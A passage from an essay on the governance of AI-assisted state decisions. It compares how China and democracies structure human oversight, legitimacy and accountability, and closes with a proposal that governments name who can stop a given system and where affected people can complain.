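| Justification | Reasons for the arrangement, ideally with tests of whether the overseers can do the job | Yes, but outsiders could not check the tests |
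| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors so that they do not depend on one client | Yes |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together | Yes |
| Limited competence of institutions | Overseers who check each other and cannot take over each other's powers | Only below the party leadership |
| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, lawsuits and possibly liability for overseers | Only where the leadership lets courts decide freely |
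| Transparency | Public information on how oversight works and how well | Only as far as the leadership permits |

Chinese institutions already apply some of these principles. For example, risky AI projects go through a second ethics review, and Yibin limits how court leaders may intervene. Such measures can reduce ordinary mistakes and corruption.

Checks by several people work less well if all the overseers have the same incentives. Laux notes that a group can protect against one corrupt member, and that a third person would make the EU's two-person check on biometric matches more useful for improving accuracy. But if a missed threat is nine times as bad for each of three officials as a wrongful detention, all three will favour detention once they think the chance of a threat is above 10 per cent. Adding one person who answers to someone else may help more than adding two who answer to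 the same superior.

The principles can also conflict. An auditor who changes clients every three years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a system works. Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives but is less sure about their effect on competence. Independent institutions therefore do not guarantee good reviews. Their particular advantage is that an appeal or a published test can expose an error that everyone in the hierarchy would rather keep quiet.

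### Three claims to legitimacy

An overseer's right to decide can rest on the same sources of legitimacy as a government's. Democracies rely partly on elections and rights, and partly on expertise and procedure. An unelected data protection commissioner, for example, knows the subject, has to give reasons for her decisions and can have them overturned in court. A party-state relies more on the results achieved under the party's leadership.

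The Chinese government says it relies on process as well as results. Its December 2021 white paper, "China: Democracy That Works", describes a "whole-process people's democracy" that combines "process-oriented democracy with results-oriented democracy", according to Xinhua's *China issues white paper on its democracy* (2021). Xinhua's *China's democracy has concrete, pragmatic practices* (2021) lists its parts as elections, consultations, decision-making, management and oversight. The white paper's first chapter places all of this under the leadership of the Communist Party.

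On this account, choosing between competing parties every few years is a narrow idea of democracy, and citizens take part more fully if officials consult them continually and then solve their problems. The criticism has some force, because Dutch parents could vote throughout the childcare benefits scandal, and regular consultation might have exposed their problems sooner.

But consultation is a weak check if the people consulted cannot remove those who ignore them. The widower in Henan can sue the office that stopped his allowance, and officials may ask for his opinion. He cannot vote for a party that would abandon the software, nor can he set up an independent association to campaign against it. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results that the ruling party claims.

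The party still has reasons to care what people think. Carrozza and colleagues point out that autocracies also depend on trust, whether in an ideology, the party's structures or the credibility of repression, and that protests in China have continued to rise despite extensive surveillance. Leaders who worry about stability will want to correct an error that angers millions of people, but they have much less reason to correct one that affects a small, unpopular minority. Voters in a democracy may not care about that minority either, so elections without enforceable rights are also an incomplete basis for legitimacy.

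### Unelected overseers and punished officials

Defenders of China's system can fairly reply that voters in democracies do not choose most of the people who oversee AI. Officials run the EU's AI Office, and companies decide what their models will refuse to do. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes technology corporations as a "quasi-governing class" with political power but no democratic legitimacy.

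Regulators' distance from voters is defensible. It is often deliberate, because it lets them rule against a popular government, and courts and legislatures can still correct them.

Accountability is weaker for companies. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, but a driver whose number plate a Flock camera records is not the customer and, even in a democracy, may not know whom to complain to. Homeowners' associations and businesses own much of the data their cameras collect, and they do not receive the legal or ethical training expected of an overseer. Sania and colleagues also found that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws on this data.

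Another fair objection is that hierarchies do punish officials, as Zhengzhou did over the red health codes. A superior who reliably punishes wrongful confirmations can raise a reviewer's threshold for confirming, just as a court can.

However, the superior also decides what counts as wrongful. Officials in Zhengzhou learned not to misuse health codes, at least in ways that cause a national scandal, while officials in Xinjiang learned that their checks were too lax. Punishing an overseer can also shield the system from blame. The EDPS warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions, and dismissing that person after a failure can have the same effect. This happens in democracies too, as Elish's "moral crumple zones" show, but there an outside investigator has a better chance of finding out who designed the overseer's job.

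### Which human has control

When governments promise that humans will keep control of AI, they rarely say which humans. Under the statement on nuclear weapons, a president has control in practice. Under China's policy on agents, the user has control, and the user may be a shopkeeper or a police bureau. Under the Russian law, control belongs mostly to the state. The person under review seldom has control.

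*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises two conditions that philosophers have proposed for "meaningful human control". The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the behaviour can be traced to a person who understood and could influence it. The Xinjiang platform arguably met the tracking condition very well, because it responded to the party committee's reasons. A system can therefore be under human control and still be disastrous for the people it judges.

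This ambiguity makes international agreement on human control easier to reach but less valuable. According to Wang, China's Global AI Governance Initiative asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and laws. The Chinese government could therefore sign a promise of human control and interpret it as control by each state. Democratic governments also avoid commitments they dislike. The United States, like China, declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026.

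The Manchester Compact that Britain wants to negotiate in 2027 could be more specific without requiring every country to hold elections. It could ask each government to name the office that can stop a given system, the body that reviews that office, and the place where an affected person can complain. China could name all three for the widower's allowance. For a platform like Xinjiang's, it could not name a place to complain, and neither could Israel for Lavender.
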